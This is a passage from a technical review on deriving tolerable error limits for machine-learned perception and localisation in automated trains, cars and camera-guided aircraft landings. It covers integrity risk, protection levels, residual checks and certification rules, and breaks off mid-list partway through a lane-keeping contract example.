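The largest European effort is R2DATO, a project of Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2025), written by engineers from several manufacturers and railways, derives tolerable failure rates for the software modules that drive the train, react to incidents and store route data. ("ATO" stands for automatic train operation.) The analysis starts with the severity of each hazard and relaxes the limit wherever an independent safeguard, such as the existing protection against speeding, would prevent the accident.

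The analysis contains no limit for missed obstacles, because the project assigned perception to a separate work package. The engineers point out that this division makes safety difficult to analyse, because stopping for an obstacle requires one module to detect it and another to react. Somebody still has to combine the results of all four work packages, and the engineers did not know whether anyone had planned to.

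Europe's Rail's *TE06 Enabler 6* gives R2DATO's goal for perception as only technology readiness level 5 or 6, the stage at which developers try out a prototype in a realistic environment. The project also tested a train that parks itself, and Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) gives its detection ranges. The system relied mainly on stereo cameras. In daylight and good visibility, it detected people at 50 to 70 metres, and other trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. If the perception system failed, the train braked and stayed stopped until the fault cleared.

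If a train reacts instantly and brakes at 0.7 m/s², a detection range of 50 to 70 metres lets it stop from 30 to 36 km/h, which may be enough in a yard. At 100 km/h, the same system would detect a person about two seconds before the train reached them.

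## Keeping a car in its lane: position error limits from road geometry

Most automated cars follow a detailed map of the lanes, so they must estimate their position on it. If the estimate is a metre off to one side, the car may drive partly in the next lane while its software places it in the middle of its own. Many developers estimate the position with neural networks that match camera or LiDAR data to the map. The error limit is a distance, derived using a method from aviation, where satellite navigation guides aircraft to the runway.

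### Alert limit, protection level and integrity risk

A navigation system can't measure its own error during operation, because it would need to know the true position. It can only estimate how large the error might be. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's encyclopaedia of satellite navigation, explains how engineers decide whether a position is good enough. Besides the alert limit, the largest error that is still safe, they use three quantities:

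- The integrity risk is the accepted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning.
- The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error becoming too large and the warning.
- The protection level is a bound, computed during operation, that the true error exceeds only with a stated small probability.

The receiver calculates the protection level by multiplying the estimated standard deviation of its error by a factor K. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* derives K from the integrity risk for normally distributed errors. For a risk of 10⁻⁷, K is 5.3. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must declare itself unavailable, even if the true error is small.

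Engineers check such a system with the Stanford diagram, which has one point for each position estimate. The horizontal axis shows the true error, which they measure with a better instrument, and the vertical axis shows the protection level. Below the diagonal, the error is larger than the bound that should have contained it. A vertical and a horizontal line mark the alert limit. With an alert limit of 0.57 metres, the regions look like this:

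| True error | Protection level | Place in the diagram | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.40 m | Above the diagonal, below the horizontal line | Normal operation |
| 0.10 m | 0.70 m | Above the horizontal line | System unavailable, although the error is small |
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | Below the diagonal, left of the vertical line | Misleading information: the bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
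| 0.80 m | 0.40 m | Below the diagonal, right of the vertical line | Hazardously misleading information: the error is dangerous and nobody gets a warning |

A diagram with no points below the diagonal is weak evidence of safety. In *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (2006), Tossaint, Samson and colleagues present a day of data from a satellite navigation test system in the Canary Islands. The ordinary diagram had no such points, but a huge number appeared when they recalculated the positions with every possible subset of the visible satellites. In the full set, good satellites had masked the bad ones.

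### From road deaths to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour

According to the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), the integrity risk should come from a hazard analysis. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived it for cars from US accident statistics. The team, at Ford, went through five steps:

1. Safety target: cars should be as safe per mile as airliners, which had 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile between 2010 and 2015. This gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile.
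2. From crashes to failures: one in 172 reported crashes is fatal. The team assumed one in 100, which is stricter, so the car may fail 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per mile.
3. Half of this goes to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical parts and half to the automated driving system, 10⁻⁸ each.
4. Localisation, the part that estimates the position, gets a tenth of the driving system's share, or 10⁻⁹ failures per mile. Its share is small because a wrong position also causes errors in planning and control.
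5. At 16 km/h (10 mph), the lowest speed at which airbags deploy, 10⁻⁹ per mile is 10⁻⁸ per hour. At the highest US speed limit it would be 8.5 × 10⁻⁸, but the team used the stricter figure for all speeds.

The target is about a fiftyfold improvement by Reid and colleagues' own figures, which include 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ road deaths per mile in 2016, although they describe it as hundredfold. The shares in steps 3 and 4 are design decisions, as in the shuttle example.

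### The box inside the lane

The alert limit comes from the geometry of the vehicle and the road. The largest US passenger vehicle is 2.1 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, and a motorway lane is 3.6 metres wide. On a straight road, a vehicle in the middle of the lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side.

A bend leaves less room. Reid and colleagues draw a box around the vehicle that contains every position it could have, given the largest permitted errors. The box must fit inside the lane. If the lane has width w and its centre line has radius r, a box of length y can have a width of at most

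x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r.

For the motorway, they allow an error of 1.5 metres forwards or backwards, which makes the box 8.8 metres long. On a curve with a radius of 150 metres, the box can be 3.54 metres wide. Subtracting the vehicle's width and halving the rest gives 0.72 metres on each side.

Part of this margin has to cover heading error, because a vehicle at a slight angle takes up more of the lane. As a rule of thumb, the sideways error plus the vehicle's length times the heading error (in radians) must stay within 0.72 metres. A heading error of 1.5 degrees uses 0.15 metres and leaves 0.57 metres for sideways error.

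For local streets, Reid and colleagues assume lanes 3.0 metres wide with a bend radius of 20 metres, or slightly wider lanes with sharper bends. They set the sideways and lengthways limits equal because both matter equally in a right-angled turn. The box then allows 0.33 metres of position error in each direction, or 0.29 metres after allowing for a heading error of half a degree.

| Direction | Motorway: alert limit (95% figure) | Local street: alert limit (95% figure) |
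|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.57 m (0.20 m) | 0.29 m (0.10 m) |
| Lengthways | 1.40 m (0.48 m) | 0.29 m (0.10 m) |
| Vertical | 1.30 m (0.44 m) | 1.40 m (0.48 m) |
| Heading, pitch and roll | 1.5° (0.51°) | 0.5° (0.17°) |

The lengthways limit on the motorway rests mostly on a judgement that half the length of a small car is close enough to find an exit. The vertical limit starts from a third of the clearance between road decks, so that the position estimate puts the car on the correct level of an interchange.

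These limits are far smaller than those in other kinds of transport. Reid and colleagues list 5 metres vertically for an aircraft's instrument landing and 2.5 metres for a train that has to know which of two parallel tracks it is on. Their road limits leave out some residential streets with lanes only 2.7 metres wide, where the largest vehicle has 0.30 metres of clearance on each side, even on a straight road. A car that operates on such streets needs a tighter limit or must be narrower.

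### Turning the limit into a 95% figure

Developers usually report accuracy as the value that 95% of errors stay below. Reid and colleagues convert their 0.57-metre limit into this form by assuming a normal distribution, in which an error exceeds 5.73 standard deviations with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The standard deviation may then be at most 0.57 / 5.73 = 0.0995 metres. Since 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations, the 95% limit is 1.96 × 0.0995 = 0.195 metres, or about 0.20.

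Under this assumption, the safety target hardly affects the accuracy requirement. If the allowed integrity risk were 100 times higher, the limit would equal 4.89 standard deviations, and the 95% accuracy requirement would loosen by only three centimetres, to 0.23 metres.

The conversion also treats a rate per hour as a share of estimates. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, point out that the risk at a single moment and the risk over a whole operation need matching definitions. If a car's errors were independent from one second to the next, each hour would contain 3,600 chances to exceed the limit, and each could have a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹². This would tighten the 95% figure to 0.16 metres.

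### The same 95% figure with a heavier tail

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not be normally distributed. This matters much more than the choice of time unit. The table compares four distributions that all have the same 95% figure of 0.195 metres:

| Distribution of errors | Share of estimates beyond 0.57 m | 95% figure needed for a share of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10⁻⁸ | 19.5 cm |
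| Laplace | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.3 cm |
| Normal, but three times as wide 1% of the time | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 cm |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.3 cm |

The third row could describe an estimator that works well except in glare. Its error exceeds the limit 50,000 times as often as it would under the normal distribution, or for nearly two seconds per hour. An ordinary test would probably not reveal this, because 1,000 independent estimates have a 60% chance of containing no error beyond 0.57 metres.

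The Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly than a normal distribution's, is also realistic. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model the position errors of the lane lines and other map elements that its network detects.

Satellite errors have heavy tails too, and navigation engineers handle them by overbounding, which means replacing the measured distribution with a simpler one that assigns at least as much probability to large errors. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, explain that a normal distribution must be very wide to cover such tails, which makes the protection level unnecessarily large. Their combination of two distributions reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% to 47%, depending on the data and the method they compared it with. But an overbound fitted to measurements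 can't account for kinds of error that are missing from them.

Learned estimators have this problem severely. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu and Campbell, 2025) reports tests of one on a 15-kilometre route in sunshine, in snow and at night. The system uses networks to compare the current camera image with images from earlier drives, then takes the position of the best match as its estimate. The average error was 2.7 metres in sunshine, 5.9 in snow and 25.6 at night. The errors in poor conditions did not follow a normal distribution.

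Wu and Campbell then used a filter to combine successive estimates, and checked how often the true position lay within a bound that should contain it 99.7% of the time. With an earlier error model, the bound contained it 94.0% of the time in sunshine, 92.1% in snow and 86.8% at night. Their own model did better, but the best results of any variant were 97.5%, 95.3% and 97.7%, so the true position still lay outside the bound 8 to 16 times as often as it should have. This bound is at three standard deviations, where errors are common enough to count, while Reid and colleagues' limit is at 5.73.

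A wrong error model can also make the position estimate itself less accurate. Wu and Campbell set the filter to discard measurements with a probability below 2.5% under the error model. In snow, the filter with the earlier model discarded 82% of all measurements, and its position estimates were off by eight kilometres on average.

### Limits that vary with the road and the traffic

Kusari and Saha (2023), in *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, consider the fixed box far too restrictive. They object to a framework that allows only one lane departure in 10⁸ hours, since human drivers and automated cars regularly leave their lane to get around obstacles. They also object that it treats all lane boundaries alike, whether an empty shoulder or another car is on the other side.

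A car can leave its lane on purpose without breaking the limit, because the limit applies to the error in the car's estimated position. When it steers around a parked van, it still needs an accurate estimate of where the oncoming lane begins. The objection about shoulders and traffic is stronger, because an error of 0.8 metres may be deadly beside a lorry but harmless beside an empty shoulder.

Kusari and Saha replace the box with a penalty that grows with the distance x by which the car crosses the line:

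P(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/λ)ᵏ)

The parameters λ and k depend on the speed limit and on which line the car crosses. At 35 m/s (126 km/h), the penalty for being half a metre over the line is 0.001 at the outer edge of the road but 0.51 between two lanes. The penalty between lanes rises as the gap in the neighbouring traffic shrinks, and doubles if the gap is half the maximum that the engineers consider.

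Kusari and Saha say that sharp bends need tighter bounds, but another factor they use for bends has the opposite effect. They multiply the penalty by the actual radius divided by the smallest permitted radius, so the penalty is largest on gentle bends.

The penalty also has no connection to an accident rate, because Kusari and Saha chose the parameter ranges by judgement. An engineer can use the penalty to steer the car but can't derive from it how often a given error may occur. Recalculating the box for each road and vehicle would keep the connection to an accident rate. Reid and colleagues suggest that a car with a detailed map could adjust its localisation effort to the road ahead, and their motorway limit already varies by vehicle, from 0.40 metres for a six-wheel pickup to 0.72 metres for a mid-size car.

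The box is too lenient in one respect, because it allots the whole margin to localisation error and assumes the car follows the middle of the lane exactly. If the steering strays 0.20 metres from the middle, only 0.37 of the 0.57 metres remain for localisation error, and the 95% figure falls to 0.13 metres.

### Partly automated cars

Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the method to cars whose driver supervises the automation. They assume that the system fails as often as a human driver does today, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, and that the supervising driver overlooks 40% of these failures. This gives 4 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per mile, 40% of today's rate. They again allot a tenth of the system's failures to localisation, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

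This rate is 100 times higher than the one for fully automated cars, mainly because the safety target is 20 times looser. The distance limits are still tighter, because Reid, Neish and Manning reserve part of the margin for map errors. For a partly automated car to stay in its lane, the error in its estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.41 metres on a motorway (0.16 metres 95% of the time) or 0.21 metres on a local street (0.08 metres 95% of the time). If the car only has to identify its lane, the motorway limit is 1.11 metres.

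The 0.41-metre limit comes from dividing a combined limit of 0.58 metres by √2. Dividing by √2 is correct for splitting a standard deviation equally between two independent errors, but it doesn't work for hard limits. If the map and the car's estimate are both wrong by 0.41 metres in the same direction, the total error is 0.82 metres.

Reid, Neish and Manning expect that cars will need two independent positioning systems, one based on satellites and one that matches sensor data to the map. Tall buildings block satellite signals but provide plenty of landmarks for map matching. In open country, where landmarks are few, the satellite system has a clear view of the sky. If the two positions disagree, the car can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it needs a third source or a safe way to stop.

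### How close learned localisation comes

Published results are hard to compare with these limits because most describe typical errors. *U-ViLAR* (2025) reports centimetre-level localisation using average errors and the share of estimates within fixed thresholds. Its finest test also starts from a position at most two metres off in each direction. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) represents the "error tail" by the 90th percentile, which leaves out the worst tenth of estimates.

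Wu and Campbell's lowest average error in sunshine was about 0.57 metres. Reid and colleagues would allow a car's position error to exceed that distance only once in 10⁸ hours. Wu and Campbell's figure also includes errors along the direction of travel, and they left out the motion sensors that a real car would use.

Finding a car's position from scratch is harder still. *BEVMAPMATCH* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines camera and LiDAR data to locate a car on a map 500 metres square without satellite navigation. It came within one metre in 39.8% of cases, nearly twice the share of the best earlier method. A car could use it to recover after losing its position, but not to stay in its lane.

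Protection levels for learned systems are at an early stage. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates them for positions estimated from camera images, a technique that could also help aircraft land. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes combining cameras with fibre-optic sensors in road tunnels. It calls its bound only a "candidate" until tests show how often the bound contains the true error.

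Driving tests alone can't provide that evidence for a risk of 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single car.

Even measuring the true error is difficult in a city. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) tests a positioning system that uses satellite signals and motion sensors. The tests took place on roads in Hong Kong, with a horizontal alert limit of 15 metres. The reference position was accurate enough to check protection levels of several metres, but not to resolve differences of a few decimetres. Testing a limit of 0.57 metres on those roads would require a more accurate reference.

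## Landing an aircraft by camera: checking the error limit in flight

Researchers are also adapting protection levels for aircraft that find the runway with a camera. A camera works without satellite signals, which can be jammed, and without the radio beams of an instrument landing system. But its errors change with distance, light and weather, so the aircraft has to recalculate the protection level throughout the approach.

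### From four corners to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three stages. A network finds the runway in the image and draws a box around it. A second network locates the runway's four corners inside the box. A conventional program then takes the corners' real coordinates from an airport database and calculates where the camera must be, and which way it must point, for the corners to appear at those pixels. The result is the aircraft's pose, given as three numbers for position and three for attitude (pitch, roll and yaw).

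Basic geometry gives the effect of a small error in the image. Take a camera with a 25-millimetre lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres wide, so that the focal length equals 7,353 pixels. A runway W metres wide at a distance of Z metres then appears

w = 7,353 × W / Z

pixels wide. At 2 km, a 50-metre runway is 184 pixels wide. If the network places the two near corners two pixels too close together, the runway looks farther away than it is, and the calculated distance is 2,022 metres. This error grows with the square of the distance, while the error from shifting the corners sideways grows only in proportion to it:

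| Distance to the runway | Runway width in the image | Distance error if the width is two pixels off | Sideways error if the near corners shift by two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 61 pixels | About 200 m | 1.6 m |
| 2,000 m | 184 pixels | 22 m | 0.5 m |
| 1,000 m | 368 pixels | 5.4 m | 0.3 m |
| 280 m | 1,313 pixels | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |

The last column assumes that another instrument supplies the attitude. Without that instrument, the sideways error can be much larger. At 2 km on a normal 3° approach, moving the aircraft one metre sideways changes the image almost exactly as a half-degree roll combined with a slight turn would. Each corner's position differs by at most a pixel between the two cases, so the program can easily confuse them.

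### The limits for an instrument approach

Engineers don't have to derive the tolerable error from accidents again, because the rules for instrument approaches already contain one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets it in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. For a Category I approach by satellite, in which the pilot must see the runway by a height of about 60 metres, the figures are:

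- horizontal alert limit: 40 metres
- vertical alert limit: 10 to 35 metres, where anything above 10 requires a safety analysis of the specific system
- integrity risk: 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach
- time to alert: six seconds

These limits assume that the pilot takes over and flies the last 60 metres by eye. An aircraft that lands itself needs tighter limits, because a runway 50 metres wide has only 25 metres on each side of its centre line, and an aircraft 40 metres off to the side would miss it.

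### Checking whether the corners fit together

The most complete attempt to meet such limits with a learned system comes from Stanford University and Airbus. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network that outputs a standard deviation for each corner in each of the two image directions. Training penalises the network for large errors paired with small standard deviations, and for standard deviations that are larger than necessary.

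Valentin and colleagues tested it on 1,261 images from LARD, a public set of runway images that come mostly from Google Earth. The network they used for the later tests was off by 0.8 pixels on average, and the standard deviation it predicted was typically about one pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20%. They chose the validation images at random, so some of the same runways may also appear in the training images. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this by assigning each airport to either training or testing.

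A network can also be confident and badly wrong, so Valentin and colleagues added a check that satellite receivers use to find faulty signals. Four corners provide eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns of the pose, and the software uses this surplus as follows:

1. It calculates the pose that best fits all four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. It projects the real runway corners back into the image from that pose.
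3. It measures how far each projected corner lies from the one the network reported. These differences are the residuals.
4. It divides the residuals by their stated uncertainty and adds up the squares. If the sum is too large to be noise, it rejects the image.

With a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per image, the threshold for the sum is 23. The published pseudocode reverses the comparison in its last step, but the text describes it correctly.

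To test the check, Valentin and colleagues took a mistake their network had made on one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and simulated it in all the validation images. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose fits both two correct near corners and a far end that is 184 metres out of place. However, this test covers only one kind of fault, and a large one. A smaller fault might pass the check and still move the calculated position by a dangerous amount.

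### A protection level that allows for a hidden fault

In August 2026 the same group published a way to calculate how large that hidden error could be. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* treats each corner as either normal or faulty. A normal corner has Gaussian errors that match its stated uncertainty, while a faulty one can be wrong by any amount in any direction. The team assumes that each corner has a 10⁻⁴ probability of being faulty, independently of the others.

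With four corners, the method can allow for only one faulty corner at a time. Each corner provides two measurements, and determining the pose takes at least six, so three corners must be fault-free.

The protection level for each direction of position or attitude is

PL = g × λ + k × σ.

The first term covers the hidden fault. The integrity risk sets the highest allowed probability that the check misses a fault. λ is the size of a fault that would be missed with that probability, measured by the residual it leaves. g is the position error per unit of that residual. The software calculates g for the worst corner and the worst direction, in which a fault moves the position a long way but leaves only a small residual. The second term is the satellite receivers' formula for ordinary noise, a factor k times the standard deviation σ.

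The team chose an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ and a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵, which give a λ of about 7 and a k of about 4.6. They then simulated approaches to a runway 50 metres wide and 3 km long, using the camera from the calculation above and one pixel of noise:

| Distance and method | Protection level along the track | Protection levels sideways and in height |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km, four corners, attitude from the image | Over 700 m | 24 to 52 m |
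| 2 km, four corners, attitude already known | Below 140 m | About 2.5 m and 6 m |
| 1 km, four corners, attitude from the image | Over 400 m | Not stated |
| 1 km, 20 points along the runway, attitude from the image | About 32 m | Not stated |

The paper doesn't report how often the system would be unavailable, but comparing it with the Category I limits gives some idea. If the horizontal limit of 40 metres also applies along the track, the four-corner system that takes its attitude from the image would be unavailable at both distances. On a 3° approach, the aircraft reaches a height of 60 metres about 840 metres before the start of the runway, so a system that is still unavailable at 1 km is of little use for this kind of approach.

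Errors along the track also affect the height the aircraft aims for. On a 3° descent, it should drop 5.2 metres for every 100 metres it travels, so misjudging the distance by 700 metres makes the target height wrong by 37 metres.

Knowing the attitude brings the sideways and height figures within the Category I limits even at 2 km, but the calculation treats the attitude as exact. At that distance, an error of a tenth of a degree in pitch or yaw shifts all four corners by 13 pixels, many times the assumed noise. The inertial sensors and the camera mounting would have to be accurate enough to prevent such a shift.

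Using more points also helps. With 30 points at 1 km, the along-track figure falls below 26 metres. However, the simulated camera at that distance is 150 metres above the runway, more than twice as high as on a 3° approach. The steeper view probably makes the figure lower than it would be in practice.

All these figures are for an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the ICAO value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Using the ICAO value would increase the four-corner protection levels by only about a fifth if the corners fail independently. Even then, the probability that two corners are faulty at once is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30% of the total risk ICAO allows.

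The protection level is also proportional to the uncertainty the network outputs. Increasing the standard deviations by 20%, as Valentin and colleagues suggest, would increase the protection level by 20%. If engineers left the standard deviations too small, the residual check would be stricter and raise more false alarms, but the protection level would be too small.

### A bound from camera geometry

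In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) prove a limit on the position error that holds for every image satisfying their assumptions. They do not use fault probabilities.

The method first divides the aircraft's possible poses into small regions. For each region, it uses the camera's geometry to calculate which pixels the runway's edges could occupy. In flight, the software keeps only those pixels and checks whether they look like a runway seen from that region. Under the assumptions of the proof, only the correct region passes. A trained network then estimates the pose from the remaining pixels. If its estimate lies outside the region, the software uses the centre of the region instead.

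The error of any estimate inside the region is at most

4 × L × δ,

where δ is the size of the region, measured in the image, and L is the largest factor by which a change in the image can change the pose. At long range L is large. As in the runway-width calculation, one pixel corresponds to about 11 metres of distance at 2 km, but to nearly 100 metres at 6 km.

The proof makes several assumptions:

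- Nothing else in the image looks like a runway.
- No stray pixels appear close to the runway's edges.
- The camera has no distortion, and the software knows the runway's exact dimensions.
- The aircraft may pitch but doesn't roll or yaw.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method with a model runway 20 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres long. They recorded 1,320 images and report the error for two, and both errors were below the bound. Preparing the filters on a laptop took about 20 minutes per region, or nine hours for 27 regions. These regions cover only three steps each in height, distance and pitch. With 100 steps in each of four quantities, there would be 100 million regions, and the same laptop would need 3,800 years. Engineers could divide the preparation among many computers before the flight, but the aircraft would still have to search through the regions for every image.

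Unlike a protection level, this is a hard bound, but it is of little use unless an engineer can show that its assumptions hold on a real approach. Tyre marks near the runway edge or a second runway in view would violate them.

### One network produces all four corners

Satellite receivers can treat most faults as separate because each satellite has its own clock and transmitter. Decades of monitoring also show how often satellites fail. In a camera landing system, one network produces all four corners from one image, so a single cause can shift several of them at once. Even a fault in one corner affects more than one measurement. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) makes the same point about drones, where each faulty image feature corrupts two or three measurements.

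The 184-metre error moves both far corners together. The residual check detected it in the tests, but the four-corner protection level doesn't allow for it. Mistaking another line for the end of the runway is a more natural error for a network than misplacing a single corner.

Even a small proportion of shared faults, which affect several corners at once, would use up the whole integrity risk allowance. Under the team's assumption, at least one corner is faulty in about four of every 10,000 images. If one in 40 of these faults were shared, the method would leave out a probability of 10⁻⁵, the entire allowance. For the ICAO figure, one in 2,000 faults would be enough.

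Some shared faults leave no residual. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect a fault if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 400 metres apart, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one perfectly. The corners are consistent with each other and the protection level is small, but the calculated position is wrong by 400 metres. Using 20 or 30 points instead of four would not help. The proof by Santa Cruz and Shoukry doesn't cover this case, because it assumes only one runway is in view. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with at least two runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

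The airport database is another shared source of error. Bougacha and colleagues found that the corner coordinates in a public database were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after the airport had repainted its markings. If the database lists a 50-metre-wide runway as 52 metres wide, a distance calculated from the width alone is wrong by 80 metres at 2 km.

Weather can also affect all the corners at once. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) tested an Airbus landing system on images from approaches to large US airports and compared its positions with accurate satellite measurements. In conditions like those in the training data, the stated uncertainty of the corners matched their errors well. In fog at Charlotte, the network failed in several images, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently reflect the failures.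 A navigation system that combined the camera with other sensors would give the camera too much weight if the stated uncertainty was too low.

Even in good conditions, the uncertainty estimates were less accurate for the calculated position than for the corners. Klushyn and colleagues say this is because the calculation ignores small errors in the camera's calibration and treats the relationship between pixels and metres as a straight line, which is inaccurate at long range. The protection-level formula relies on the same straight-line approximation.

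Klushyn and colleagues also discard corners with a high stated uncertainty. This improves the match between stated and actual errors, but it removes measurements that the residual check needs. If a system calculates all six numbers of the pose, discarding one of four corners leaves no spare measurements for the check. The Airbus system calculates only the three position coordinates, so it still has three spare measurements after discarding a corner.

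Nobody has yet measured how often a corner is faulty. By the rule of three, supporting the assumed probability of 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 independent images without a fault. Valentin and colleagues' 1,261 images could support a limit of one fault in 420 at best. LARD 2.0 has around 110,000 images, but they show only about 980 runways in clear weather, and half of the airports are set aside for testing. If faults depend on a runway's markings, the sample size is the number of runways, not images. A fault-free result on 490 runways would then support a limit of about 0.6%. Measuring how often two corners fail together requires a separate count.

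### European and US rules at the end of 2026

The European rules for learned components in aircraft are still proposals. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which form a general framework (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, but the overview that EASA (2026) presented to other authorities in September doesn't mention one.

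EASA also publishes guidance for companies that want approval before the rules are final. In June 2026 it released a draft of the third edition, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers advanced automation for the first time, including operations with no human present.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the applicant and the FAA agree in an "issue paper" on the evidence needed for a specific product. The avionics company Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose this function because an error would have little effect on safety.

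Both authorities support a joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It describes how to manage the training data, design and verify the model, and transfer it to the aircraft's computer. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In early December 2026 the standard is still a draft. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December as the target, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

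Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about the standard because it focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in that estimate and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input. A landing system's error limit would fit among these requirements.

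For now, the main obstacle to landing by camera is how critical the function is. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition of the standard covers only levels C and D, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at level A or B. EASA also won't lower the level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. A camera that guides an aircraft to touchdown with nothing to correct it would normally fall under level A, so the first approved systems will more likely advise a pilot who can see the runway or reach it with other instruments.

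## Lane tracking and taxiing by camera: error limits computed from a safety proof

Reid and colleagues' limit for lane keeping assumes that the car follows the middle of the lane exactly. A real car wanders, and how far it wanders depends partly on how its controller reacts to errors in the estimated position. Several research groups therefore use the reverse calculation that Rueß and Burton describe in general terms. They specify the states that the vehicle must never reach, such as being outside its lane, and use the equations of the vehicle and its controller to calculate which perception errors can occur without the vehicle reaching those states. They have done this for cars, a farm robot and a taxiing aircraft.

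### A limit that depends on the controller

Suppose a car is y metres from the centre line and the perception system reports y + e, where e is the error. At each time step the controller removes a fraction k of the reported offset. A disturbance d, such as wind or a sloping road, pushes the car sideways by at most D metres. The next offset is

y' = y − k(y + e) + d.

The car must stay within W metres of the centre line. The worst moment comes when it is already at the edge, the disturbance pushes outwards at full strength, and the perception system reports the car closer to the centre than it is. If the error is at most E, the next offset is then at most W − k(W − E) + D. For k between 0 and 1, this stays within W as long as

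E ≤ W − D/k.

With W = 1 metre, the limit changes with the controller and the disturbance as follows:

| Share of the offset corrected per step (k) | Largest disturbance per step (D) | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.2 | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.1 | 0.1 m | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 m | 0 |

A network whose errors never exceed 0.4 metres is safe in the first two rows and unsafe in the other two. The limit is therefore a property of the whole loop of perception, controller and vehicle.

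The formula's limit is stricter than brief errors require, because it allows for the worst error at every step. With k = 0.2, D = 0.1 and an error limit of 0.6 metres, a car that starts in the centre crosses the one-metre line only after 11 consecutive steps with the worst error and disturbance.

The tolerable error also depends on where the car is. In the centre of the lane, a single error of 4.5 metres would still leave the car within its limits after one step. But the car could then be at the edge, where the perception system must not place it more than 0.5 metres too close to the centre. A perception contract can account for this by giving each state its own set of allowed errors.

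### Computing a contract for a lane-keeping car

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues computed a contract of this kind for LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. They did not try to prove anything about LaneNet itself, which processes colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. The largest images they knew of in a comparable proof were black-and-white and 16 × 16 pixels.

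They tested a simulated electric car driving at 10 km/h in a lane four metres wide. The perception software outputs the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane, and the controller calculates a steering angle from these two values ten times per second. The car must never be more than two metres from the lane centre. To guarantee this, the team imposed the stricter requirement that a combined measure of offset and heading error never grow from one step to the next.

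They built the contract in four steps:

1. They divided the car's possible states into cells. One cell, for example, contains all states with an offset of 0.9 to 1.2 metres and a heading of 12 to 15 degrees.
2. They ran LaneNet on images from each cell and fitted a linear relationship between the true values and the reported ones. This captures systematic bias, such as a tendency to report the car too far left.
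3. Starting from the value that this relationship predicts, a solver searched for the nearest output that would make the controller violate the requirement in the next step.
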